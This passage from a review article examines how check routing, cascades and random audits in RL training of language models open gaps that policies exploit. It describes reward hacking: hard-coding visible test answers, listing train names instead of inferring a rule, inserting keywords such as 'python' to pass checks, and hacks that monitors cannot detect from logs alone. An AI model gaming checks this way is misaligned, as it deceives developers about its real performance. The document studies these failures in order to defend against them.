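The router was slightly more accurate than checking everything, though the difference could be chance. It clearly reduced the share of questions on which a check turned a right answer into a wrong one, from 2.2% to 1.0%. But doubling the token limit on first answers gave about the same accuracy as the router with 28% fewer tokens. Many first answers had failed because they hit the limit, so the router was largely making up for a limit that was too low. On GSM8K, too, a higher limit matched the router's accuracy with fewer tokens.

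Checking more can also do harm. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

*CURVE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a more favorable result for adaptive checking. Its method adjusts how readily it accepts an answer and how much weight it gives each check, and it balanced cost and accuracy better than fixed budgets did. The weights depend on how much the checks agree with one another, so checks that share a mistake could be given more weight. The paper's analysis also suggests that the checks carry little information under some conditions.

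### A comparison with every fixed choice

*ROUTEAUDIT* makes the comparison that most routing studies lack. Hu and colleagues tested routers against every fixed set of the available checks, using 1,319 GSM8K questions. Each question came with two stored answers, one from a small model and one from a larger model. The larger model was right 89% of the time. There were two versions of the small model, one right 45% of the time and the other 65%. The system had to pick one of the two answers with the help of up to three checks:

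- The small model estimates whether its own answer is right.
- A comparison check looks at whether the two answers match and asks the larger model to judge them.
- The larger model estimates whether its own answer is right.

A router started with only the question, called a check, and used the result to decide whether to call another. When the router stopped, a small neural network combined the verdicts and picked an answer. The routers and the fixed plans used the same network, so any difference in score came from the choice of checks.

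The team tested each of the two versions of the small model with the first two checks and again with all three, for four set-ups in total. Two checks allow three fixed plans, and three checks allow seven. The team also included a fixed plan of never answering, which has no cost and earns no credit. Without it, a router that always declined to answer when checks were expensive would appear to have made a clever choice.

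At the study's main price, the score was:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{checks called}}{\text{checks available}}$$

The table shows the set-up with the better small model and two checks.

| Plan | Checks per question | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison check only | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.848 |
| Both checks | 2.00 | 89.8% | 0.798 |
| Best router (contextual bandit) | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.848 |
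| Router trained with a PPO-style method | 1.03 | 89.3% | 0.842 |
| Router trained with a GRPO-style method | 0.99 | 85.6% | 0.806 |
| Linear router | 1.16 | 82.3% | 0.766 |

In all four set-ups, the comparison check alone was as accurate as the full set of checks. A developer could therefore drop half or two-thirds of the calls without losing accuracy or needing a router. The best router had learned to call the comparison check every time, so comparing it only with the full set would have made its 50% saving look like a benefit of routing. A developer may not always find the best fixed plan in advance, though. In one of the four set-ups, the data set aside for choosing a plan favored the larger model's self-check, which was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the full set.

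Hu and colleagues trained 480 routers, covering six learning methods, four kinds of input, four set-ups and five random seeds. At the main price, no method beat the best fixed plan in any set-up. The best method tied with the fixed plan when there were two checks and scored slightly lower when there were three (0.8636 against 0.8645 with the better small model).

Earlier routers from the same project had done worse, losing 3.8 to 17.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with running both checks. A simple cascade, which ran the second check only when the first had low confidence, lost 5.6 points with the better small model and 20.0 with the weaker one. The largest losses came mainly from accepting answers too early because the small model was confident in them. An uneven rule for combining verdicts also contributed. Correcting that rule nearly eliminated the loss in one set-up but left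 large losses in the other three.

### How much a perfect router could add

To test whether the routers failed because there was nothing to gain, Hu and colleagues calculated the score of a perfect router, which picks the best set of checks for each question in hindsight and which no real router could match. At the main price, a perfect router that always calls at least one check scored 0.011 to 0.017 above the best fixed plan. The upper bound on its advantage was 0.034 to 0.045, depending on the set-up, after allowing for sampling error and the option of giving no answer.

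The team had chosen 0.01 as the smallest worthwhile gain, so these results don't rule out a useful router. The team also hasn't confirmed that its method for calculating this bound is as reliable as the nominal 95% confidence level implies.

The experiment also had little power to detect small improvements. In simulations with a true gain of 0.03, the statistical procedure detected a positive gain only 44.1% of the time. With a true gain of 0.01, it did so 2.7% of the time. The procedure has to be strict because it tests hundreds of comparisons at once. The lack of a statistically clear gain is therefore weak evidence that no router improves results. There is stronger evidence that these 480 routers mostly either learned to copy a fixed plan or did worse.

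At other prices, choosing checks case by case could have gained more, but the trained routers mostly failed to achieve this. The team tried 16 other prices in each of the four set-ups, including one at which checks were free. In 45 of those 64 cases, a perfect router would have gained more than 0.01, while the estimated upper bound on the trained routers' gain was 0.01 or less. When the price of time is high, for example, a perfect router uses the small model's quick self-check whenever that model is right. Either the trained routers didn't have enough information to recognize those questions, or they failed to learn from it.

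### Judges with different strengths

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* gives a more encouraging picture. Its method uses labeled answers to measure how much each judge would add to the current panel. The panel's verdicts are first turned into a probability that the answer is right. The panel's error, $R(S)$, is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The value of adding judge $j$ to panel $S$ is the reduction in error:

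$$g(j \mid S) = R(S) - R(S \cup \{j\})$$

Suppose 80% of the answers in a group with the same current verdicts are right. The error for that group is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A new judge's verdict raises the chance of being right to 95% for two-thirds of the answers and lowers it to 50% for the other third. The average error falls to about 0.115, a reduction of 0.045.

A copy is a judge that adds almost nothing, even if it comes from a different company. A complement reduces the error across all answers. A specialist is worth calling only for one category of answer, such as one type of question. The method adds the most valuable complement first, then the next, and stops when no remaining judge reduces the error by at least 0.005. It then searches within each category for specialists. The category has to be known before the call, because a router can't choose a judge based on information that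 is available only after paying for a call.

The study applied this to several tasks with panels of up to seven judges and automatic checks. It counted an LLM call as 1 unit of cost and an automatic check as 0.1. In the MBPP task, the panel had to identify programs that passed the public tests but would fail hidden ones. In LLMBar, it had to decide which of two responses followed an instruction better, and some pairs were designed to mislead judges.

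| Plan | MBPP error | MBPP cost | LLMBar error | LLMBar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cascade | 0.0225 | 1.06 | 0.2107 | 2.52 |
| Best fixed panel of similar size | 0.0117 | 1.61 | 0.1967 | 2.50 |
| Complements and specialists | 0.0097 | 1.52 | 0.1884 | 3.46 |
| All judges, simple combination | 0.0158 | 6.10 | 0.2118 | 7.00 |
| All judges, best trained combination | 0.0067 | 6.10 | 0.1804 | 7.00 |

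On MBPP, the method reached 99.0% accuracy at a quarter of the full panel's cost, compared with 96.2% for the simple combination of all judges. On LLMBar, it reached 73.3%, compared with 66.9% for all seven judges and 68.2% for the best single judge. The simple cascade was cheaper on both tasks, but its predictions were less accurate. It calls judges in a fixed order and cannot skip to the one that suits the case.

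Running every judge and training a good way to combine them still gave the lowest error on LLMBar. The gap was larger on two other tasks. The full panel's error was 0.0536 against 0.0678 on MATH-500, and 0.0201 against 0.0291 on RewardBench, a test of judges' preferences. When mistakes are serious enough, running every judge can be the right choice.

Adding four exact duplicates of one judge to the LLMBar panel did not change the method's cost or error. Another method, which weighted all the judges by their estimated reliability, made 11 calls instead of 7, and its error rose from 0.2058 to 0.2860 because the duplicated judge now had five votes.

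### Why the two studies differ

On MBPP, the method found no specialists and used the same small panel of checks for every program, so its saving doesn't show that routing works. *ROUTEAUDIT* found the same kind of saving with a single check, and both studies attribute it to dropping redundant checks. MBPP was also an unusually easy case, because the hidden-test check was the strongest signal and cost a tenth as much as an LLM judge, whereas in training the strong check is normally the expensive one.

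On LLMBar, the method did choose judges by category, and it had two advantages over the routers in *ROUTEAUDIT*. First, its judges came from several model families, whereas the checks in *ROUTEAUDIT* examined the same two answers, partly with the same model, and made many of the same mistakes. The correlation between the small model's self-check and the other two checks ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. Second, the benchmark labels each pair with the type of trap it contains, if any, and the method used that label to choose a judge. The routers in *ROUTEAUDIT* had to work out which check would help from the question and earlier verdicts. Answers in training aren't labeled with the kind of mistake they contain, although a developer usually knows the type of task.

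The comparisons also differ in strictness. Hu and colleagues tested every fixed plan, whereas *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* compares its method with only a handful of the 127 fixed panels possible with seven judges. A better fixed panel might have closed some of the gap on LLMBar. One sign of this is that a stricter stopping rule cut the average number of calls from 3.46 to 2.00 and also slightly lowered the error, from 0.1884 to 0.1834.

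A third task, JailbreakBench, in which judges decide whether a response is safe, gives the clearest measure of what routing itself adds. A fixed small panel had an error of 0.1199 with 1.90 calls. Adding specialists, chosen using the output of an existing safety classifier, lowered the error to 0.1094 with 2.29 calls and raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01, so this evidence is only suggestive.

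Choosing specialists also takes a lot of labeled data. On MBPP, halving the labels from 150 to 75 tripled the error. On LLMBar, the plan made with half the labels performed about as well as the plan made with all of them, but on average only a quarter of the calls that appeared in either plan appeared in both. When a plan changes this much with the sample, the judges in it may not be real specialists. The study recommends collecting more labels before relying on judges that the method selects only occasionally.

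### Thorough checks on few answers or light checks on many

With a fixed budget, checking each answer more thoroughly means checking fewer answers. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off for five AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design (CAD). A program might draw a bracket correctly but fail when someone changes the thickness or moves a hole. The researchers prepared 16 such edits for each design task and estimated how often each system's programs failed after an edit.

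The uncertainty in that estimate has three sources. If an evaluation covers $q$ tasks, with $n$ programs spread evenly over them and $k$ of the 16 edits tested on each program, the variance is:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{q} + \frac{V_{\text{program}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{edit}}}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{16}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{task}}$ measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, $V_{\text{program}}$ measures how much a system's attempts at the same task differ, and $V_{\text{edit}}$ measures how much the results differ between edits of the same program. Testing more edits reduces only the last term. If the extra edits leave less money for tasks or programs, the first two terms grow.

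Testing all 16 edits per program instead of 4 raised the error of the overall estimate by 69% for one system and lowered it by 58% for another. Much of the difference came from the cost of generating a program. For the first system, generating a program cost 1 unit, the same as testing one edit, so the total per program rose from 5 units to 17, and the evaluation covered 48 programs instead of 184. For the second system, generating a program cost 16 units, so the total rose only from 20 to 32, and the evaluation still covered 30 tasks, down from 46.

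Yang and colleagues used a preliminary sample to predict whether more edits would help, and were right in 19 of 20 comparisons. But adjusting the plan for each system didn't beat the best fixed number of edits on average. In the main experiment, testing all 16 edits gave an average error score of 0.471, compared with 0.502 for the adjusted plans. In a second set of tasks, an adjusted plan had the lower error, 0.667 compared with 0.742. Neither comparison counts the preliminary sample, which used between about 28% of the evaluation budget and more than five times that budget.

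This result concerns estimates of a system's average failure rate. A developer who needs to know whether a specific program is safe still gains from testing every edit. The same tension applies to audits during training, where the more a strong check costs, the fewer accepted answers anyone examines.

### Results from stored answers

*ROUTEAUDIT* and the judge-panel experiments used answers collected before the routers made any choices. Some routers in *ROUTEAUDIT* learned by methods modeled on GRPO, but the models that had written the answers received no reward and could not adapt to the checks.

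Khosravi and Huo did update their models in five experiments, by training them on answers that had passed the check. However, the check ran on every answer, and passing it was the definition of a correct answer, so a hack that passed would have counted as a success.

A router that performs well on stored answers could therefore do badly in training. For example, it might send short programs to a few visible tests and long ones to a full suite, because short programs have usually been correct in the past. A short program that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests would then earn full reward, and training would make such programs more common. Testing the router on stored answers would not reveal this increase, because the set of answers is fixed.

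## Why does a model in training find the checks that are skipped?

A policy can learn to exploit a router without any information about how the router works. The policy's answers vary from one rollout to the next, and training reinforces the ones that pass. Wrong answers that reach the strong check fail and become rarer, while those that get only a weaker check can pass and become more common. Eventually, most of the policy's wrong answers are the kind that the router sends only to the weaker check.

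The process can start from a rare accident. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack that passes, a batch of 256 rollouts has about a 23% chance of containing one, so several steps may go by before training reinforces the first hack. If each later step doubles the odds of a hack relative to an honest attempt, hacks make up about half of all answers after ten more steps. A model that reasons about how the scoring works might try the hack on purpose. The first success would then come sooner, but the training update would be the same.

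### The openings that routing creates

The simplest opening is a kind of answer that the strong check never examines. If the full suite runs only on programs longer than 50 lines, a hard-coded program gets a reward of 0 at 60 lines but 1 at 40 lines, so training teaches the policy to write shorter hacks. The full suite's records would look reassuring because it would catch fewer and fewer hacks, even as the policy produced more.

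Stopping early has a similar effect. In a cascade, an answer that passes the first check never reaches the second, so the policy isn't penalized for a flaw that only the second could catch. The policy gains most from whatever the first check readily accepts, such as a comment claiming that all tests passed. Later checks run only on answers that the first could not settle, so their error rates are weak evidence about the answers that never reached them.

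Many routers rely on signals that the policy can influence, such as its confidence. Suppose a router runs the strong check on 50% of tentative-sounding answers and 5% of confident-sounding ones. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 either way. A wrong answer that passes the cheap check earns 0.5 on average if it sounds tentative and 0.95 if it sounds confident. Training therefore pushes wrong answers towards confident wording, until confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *ROUTEAUDIT*, the largest losses came from accepting answers too early because the small model was confident, even though training had not rewarded that model for confidence. Agreement between judges has the same weakness if the judges share errors, because an answer that exploits a shared error gets a unanimous verdict.

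When training relies heavily on a few checks, the policy gets more practice against each one. The rule that picks the check with the most information per unit of cost sent every answer to one of the same two judges. Over 40 steps of 256 rollouts each, the policy would make 10,240 attempts to satisfy them. A hack that works on only one check gains the full reward each time if that check is used for every rollout, but little on average if it is used for 5% of them.

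### When the old error rates no longer apply

A router also needs estimates of how often each check is wrong, which can go out of date. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, and the cheap check passes 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The router stops checking once an answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. At first, an answer that passes the cheap check once meets this threshold, but training then shifts the wrong answers towards the kind the check accepts, until 60% of them pass.

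| Out of 1,000 answers | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 50 | 300 |
| Average reward | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| Share of passing answers that are correct | 90% | 61% |
| Share that the router assumes | 90% | 90% |

The router still stops after one pass, and the rise in reward looks like progress even though the policy solves no more problems. Updating only part of the calibration makes the error worse. If the developer re-estimates how many answers are correct but keeps the old pass rates, the higher pass rate implies that 79% are correct. The router would then give a passing answer a 97% chance of being correct.

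Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem either, even if the calls are independent. The chance that a wrong answer passes three times in a row rises from 0.1% under the old figures to 21.6% under the new ones. But a small random audit would reveal the change. Out of 20 passing answers, the developer should expect about two to be wrong under the old figures and almost eight under the new ones.

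*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robot control, describes this as a general problem. Training against a check changes the answers the check later receives, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round. There is less direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a check that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one, but nobody had trained those models against the check. They note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers.

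*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training reward with scores from a panel of reference judges during training on medical and science questions. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge kept improving.

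Calibration doesn't always deteriorate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with a judge that gives a probability instead of a verdict, and compared those probabilities with an answer key over 25,600 answers per run. The calibration error, which measures the typical gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual success rates, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the trained model's true accuracy. Developers can't know in advance whether a given judge's calibration will deteriorate, so they have to keep comparing its judgments with correct labels during training.

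### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the example above, the number of correct answers stayed the same. Moya and colleagues worked out when it falls. They track two quantities: the share of answers that the check accepts, $p$, and the share of accepted answers that are hacks, $q$, which they call the hacked share. The average reward is $p$, and the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. These invented figures show how the two can move apart:

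| Stage | Accepted (reward) | Hacked share | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| End | 80% | 45% | 44% | 36% |

Between the start and the middle, the hacked share triples but correctness still improves, because many more answers pass. After that, correctness falls while reward keeps rising. With a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever:

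$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model's parameters link different kinds of answer. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when:

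$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. In the prime-number task, a policy might learn to study the visible examples more closely, which helps it write correct programs but could help even more with hard-coding. Learning to handle large inputs would help more with correct programs than with hard-coding, so the leakage would be negative.

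The second term is hack bias. Hacks earn reward, so they contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. This term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

The simplest case is one prompt with three possible answers, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. For example, training favors the correct answer if its probability is 30% and the hack's is 20%, and favors the hack if those probabilities are swapped. In a language model, where answers share parameters, the threshold can be above or below one half and can change during training.

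Moya and colleagues also tested small simulated policies that started with different hacked shares. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The theory assumes that the check never changes and never rejects a correct answer. It also assumes gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Real training takes larger steps based on a sample of answers, so the conditions are only a guide to the direction of training. The theory still applies to a router with fixed, deterministic rules, because the whole route acts as one check that accepts or rejects each answer, but it doesn't apply to a router that the developer recalibrates during training.

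### Why some gaps grow and others shrink

Shared parameters also link different prompts, which helps explain why studies disagree about whether training amplifies hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from an idealized case in which a penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, training makes accepted answers more likely but leaves the ratio of hacks to correct answers on each prompt unchanged. In actual training, this ratio can change because an update on one prompt affects the others. A wrong answer becomes more likely with training on prompts whose checks accept it, and less likely with training on prompts whose checks reject it.

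One experiment tested this with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. The experiment varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the figure ended at 16.0%, but runs varied too much for this to count as a clear rise. With GRPO, it rose by 66 percentage points. The effect disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the model.

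They then compared two repairs to the check that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the wrong answer that all problems shared, and 90.9% when they removed the scattered wrong answers. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

For routing, this suggests that skipping the strong check for a whole class of tasks is riskier than skipping it for the same number of unrelated answers, because one trick may then work across the class. But the evidence comes from a model with about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. Even the scattered errors grew at high learning rates.

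### Why more records from the same check don't help

Moya and colleagues prove that if the only feedback on correctness comes from the check itself, no training log, however detailed, can guarantee that a developer will spot hacks.

The proof compares two training runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts, check and random numbers. Every accepted answer is correct in one run, while some are hacks in the other. The first answer is the same in both runs, so the check gives it the same reward and training makes the same update. The second answer is therefore also the same, as is every later one. A monitor that reads only the logs must raise the alarm in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

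Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't help to identify them, because any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks would produce the same logs as the opposite division. A monitor that labels an answer correctly under one division mislabels it under the other. For the same reason, no method can guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which is reducing hacks without also reducing correct answers. An update that removes hacks under one division removes correct answers under the other.

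Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model has the same limitation, because the penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. For example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model is 0.02, the probability of a hack can differ from its starting value by at most 10 percentage points, up or down. In the multiplication experiment, a strong penalty stopped training from suppressing the scattered errors, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

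These results rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but a monitor can still work on a particular one. Someone who reads a program and finds a three-line table of the visible answers is using knowledge of the task that isn't built into the check. Running a strong check on some of the accepted answers also adds information, and Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training update.

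### How many audits make a hack unprofitable?

Audits also change what a hack earns on average. Let a pass earn $a$, an honest failure $b$ and a caught hack $c$. If the strong check examines a random share $r$ of the passing answers and catches every hack it sees, a hack earns $(1-r)a + rc$ on average. This is worse than failing when:

$$r > \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0, the threshold depends on the penalty. If a caught hack counts as a failure ($c$ = 0), the threshold is 100%, so even auditing every pass only lowers the reward for hacking to that for failing. With $c$ = −1, the threshold is 50%, and with $c$ = −4 it is 20%. If the strong check catches 80% of the hacks it is run on, the threshold for $c$ = −1 rises to 62.5%.

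The comparison with failure suits tasks that the model can't solve. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$, it earns $sa + (1-s)b$ on average, and the threshold becomes:

$$r > (1-s)\,\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Threshold if $c$ = 0 | Threshold if $c$ = −1 | Threshold if $c$ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| 70% | 30% | 15% | 6% |
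| 90% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

A task needs more audits when the model is less likely to solve it honestly. A single audit rate for all tasks is therefore likely to be higher than necessary on easy problems and too low on hard ones.

In GRPO, the effect also depends on the rest of the group. Li, Wang and colleagues consider a group in which every passing answer is a hack and an audit catches them all. Setting $c$ equal to $b$ gives the whole group the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training no longer pushes towards the hacks. Setting $c$ to $2b - a$ makes training push against them. With this penalty, the threshold for an unsolvable task is 50% for any $a$ and $b$. Their random audits used this penalty, but in one environment they covered only about a third of passes and failed to suppress hacking. This is consistent with the threshold, although not all the tasks were unsolvable.

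### Heavy fines and announced patrols

The threshold resembles a result in the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. The equivalent in training would be to audit one pass in 1,000 and make the penalty very large.

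Combining rare audits with large penalties is a poor plan in training because deterrence works differently there than in Becker's model. A driver may slow down because somebody else was fined, but a policy changes only after training penalizes its own answers. If the policy produces 16 passing hacks per step and the audit rate is 0.1%, a 40-step run has a 53% chance of catching none of them, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference.

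The other difference is that GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of an extreme reward. Li, Wang and colleagues show that in a group of 16, the advantage of a caught hack can't fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. As the penalty grows, the other 15 answers all approach an advantage of +0.25, including any hacks the audit missed.

Becker's conclusion was less extreme for offenders who like risk, because raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. He cites data on seven types of serious crime in the United States that fit this pattern. Frequent audits with moderate penalties are also safer in training, though the reason is how the policy learns rather than any taste for risk.

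A limited number of audits can be random or predictable. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares announcing what an exam will cover to announcing where the police will look for speeding drivers. The best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Announcing exactly what the test will cover works better for students who find learning hard, because it concentrates their incentives, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

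Whether random audits deter hacking depends on how often the model can solve the tasks honestly. Suppose a developer can audit 20% of passes, and a caught hack earns $c$ = −1. If the model can solve 70% of the tasks honestly, the audit threshold is 15%, so random audits make hacking worse than honest work on every task. If it can't solve any of them, the threshold is 50%, and a hack still earns 0.6 on average under random audits. Concentrating the audits on a recognizable 30% of the tasks would raise the audit rate there to 67%, and a hack on those tasks would lose 0.33 on average, but hacks on the other 70% would earn the full reward.

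Predictable audits are riskier when training a policy than when testing Lazear's students. The same trick works on every unaudited task, and shared parameters could spread it to other tasks. Random selection avoids this because whether an audit follows doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime. That result doesn't carry over directly to training, because an unannounced step of heavy auditing affects the model only after it has produced its answers, and the lightly audited steps that follow can reinforce hacking again.

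### Appeals and higher courts

Audits and penalties work worst on impossible tasks, such as repairing a program when a necessary file is missing, because a hack is the only way to earn reward. A developer could let the model report the fault and reward it for doing so. If a justified report earns 0.5 and a caught hack earns −1, the audit rate needed to deter hacking falls from 50% to 25%.

Rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible requires protection against false reports. If every such report received a reward of 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of solving a task would get more reward by calling it impossible. The reward should depend on evidence that another check can confirm, such as a directory listing that shows a file is missing. The model could also state the probability that its report will be accepted, and the square of its error could be subtracted from the reward.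 The penalty for a rejected report would then be 0.81 if the model had stated 90% and 0.01 if it had stated 10%.

A developer can extend this idea into something like a court system, which also has to reach verdicts with fallible judges and parties who gain from misleading them. Disputed verdicts would go to a separate, more expensive check, with human reviewers at the top. The system would record past hacks and use them to write new tests, so that old tricks stop working. After each task, the model could also get a separate reward for accurately reporting its own hacks. That reward must not affect the training of the original answer, or the model could learn to hack to have something to report.

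Such a system makes hacking harder, but it still depends on the final reviewer being right. Checks that write new tests may also become unfair, for example by requiring something that wasn't in the task. The policy can get as much feedback from the checks as the developer is willing to compute, but the checks have only a limited number of reliable examples of what people intended. The argument of Moya and colleagues implies that another layer of checking guarantees nothing unless it adds knowledge about correctness that the first check lacks.

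Even with appeals and self-reports, some random audits have to cover cases that nobody has disputed. Otherwise, a hack that passes the first check and that the model doesn't report would never reach a higher check.

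## Which gaps have models exploited in experiments?

In training experiments, models have exploited gaps in a check mainly when one trick worked across many tasks. Tests that let through a different wrong answer on each task have done much less harm, at least to small models. Adding a stronger check has closed some gaps but opened others, because the new check can have weaknesses the old one lacked.

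Most of these experiments vary the quality of a fixed check. One trained a model against a simple cascade, but none used a router that chose checks based on each answer, so we can only infer how the results apply to adaptive routing.

### Leaky tests that small models did not learn to exploit

A direct way to measure the harm from a weak check is to train the same model twice, once with the weak check and once with a stricter one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three original tests, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more. One version of the training rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, using five random seeds per version. Zhang preregistered the main comparison,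 fixing the hypothesis and the threshold before seeing any results.

About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the version trained on the extra tests. But on 292 problems neither had trained on, the version trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang set in advance.

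Wrongly rewarded programs also didn't become more common during training. Zhang found no such increase with two other models, of 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, even after 800 training steps, though this longer test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them.

The likely reason is that the tests accepted ordinary mistakes rather than a trick, and a mistake that passes on one problem usually doesn't help with the next. On the problem that most persistently produced such mistakes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

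The extra, stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that had earned reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Some of the others were correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected. The experiment is good evidence that a test suite that passes some wrong programs can be fairly harmless, but only for short problems and small models. A larger model might find a trick that works on many problems.

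### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The weak check applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given labels. A model can pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

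The stricter check renames the trains and cars before applying the rule, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each check. In the run with the weak check, they also recorded the score the stricter check would have given. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak check's score kept rising while the stricter check's score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the stricter check, the difference stayed close to zero. They did only one run per check, so the timing could differ in a repeat.

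Several finished models from 2025 use the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano used it on 368 of 1,000 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest and none of the 250 easiest. GPT-5 mini used it on no tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model never used it, while a successor trained with longer reinforcement learning used it 13 times. None of the eight models apparently trained without RLVR used it, although Helff and colleagues had to guess how the closed models were trained.

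The concentration of hacks on hard tasks fits the audit thresholds calculated earlier, because a hack has the largest advantage when an honest attempt is likely to fail. A router that saved money by skipping the strong check on hard problems would therefore skip it where this model cheats most. There is little reason to route in this case, though, because the strong check applies the same rule to a renamed copy of the task and so should cost little more than the weak one.

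### Random errors and learnable errors

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error if producing more of the answers that trigger the error raises its reward, as listing train names does.

Egashira and colleagues compared systematic errors with random ones by adding both kinds to an otherwise perfect check. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

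| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right value | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
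| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because the model developed a different habit with each. With "Certainly", it mostly put the word in front of sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model began to write code and invent its output. Training rewarded this habit, and the model lost its ability to do the sums.

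Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect check would have given to all the answers containing a pattern. If half the answers in each group are right, a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one has −1. If answers containing a certain keyword are right 30% of the time, that keyword would then have a conditional advantage of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

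Patterns that were common at the start tended to lead to collapse if their value was negative and to a stall if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative value mostly died out, because answers containing them scored lower on the part of the check that still worked. A rare hack therefore spreads only if it gets a higher reward than the policy's usual answers often enough for training to pick it up.

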